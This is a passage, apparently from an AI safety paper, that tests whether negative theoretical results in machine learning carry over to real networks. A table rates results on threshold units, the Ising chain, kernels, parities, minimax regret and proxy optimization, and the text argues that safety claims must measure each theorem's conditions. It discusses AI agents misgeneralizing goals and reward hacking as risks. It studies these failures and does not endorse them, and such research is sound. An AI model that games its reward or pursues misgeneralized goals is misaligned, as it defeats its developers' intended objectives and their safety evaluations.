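### Applying the criteria

The table applies the five criteria to the main negative results. For the Ising chain, the question is whether the result carries over to three-dimensional magnets.

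| Negative result | Same measure? | Assumptions hold? | Covers what training reaches? | Recurs in different models? | Onset predicted and confirmed? | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit cannot compute XOR | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The Ising chain is never magnetic | Yes | No | Not applicable | Only in other chains | No | No |
| A linear autoencoder gains nothing from superposition | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Only to linear readouts of uncorrelated features |
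| A fixed kernel cannot learn modular addition from a small share of the table | Partly | Only in the kernel regime | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only to networks that stay in that regime |
| Linear networks have no shortcut bias | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Agents near the minimax optimum do not misgeneralize | Yes | Not in most of the training runs that failed | No | Partly | Partly | Only if regret is low on every level |
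| Optimizing a proxy under the normal model never lowers the true reward | Yes | No | Yes, for best-of-n | Partly | No | Only while the average true reward rises with the proxy |
| Gradient descent cannot learn large random parities | Yes | Yes, with large batches and limited precision | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, under those conditions |
| Fine-tuning cannot learn what the initial kernel cannot | Partly | Depends on the prompt and learning rate | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only if the kernel stays fixed in the relevant directions |

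The parity result carries over best, but it concerns a failure to learn rather than harmful behavior. The results that would be most reassuring about goal misgeneralization and reward hacking hold only under conditions that someone has to verify for each system.

A safety claim based on such a theorem should therefore state the theorem's condition and include a measurement of it. The claim "This agent will not misgeneralize because we trained it to minimize worst-case regret" is weak. It becomes much stronger if the developers searched hard for high-regret levels, using a method that could have found them, and found none. They also need to repeat the measurement after further training, since a change that improves accuracy can violate the condition.

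How much the theorem lowers the risk depends on how likely the network is to meet the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier calculation, that likelihood was only 20%, so the chance of failure fell only from 50% to 40%. If measurements raised that likelihood to 90%, the chance of failure would fall to 5%. All of the remaining risk would come from the possibility that the measurements were wrong or missed something, so further testing should concentrate there.
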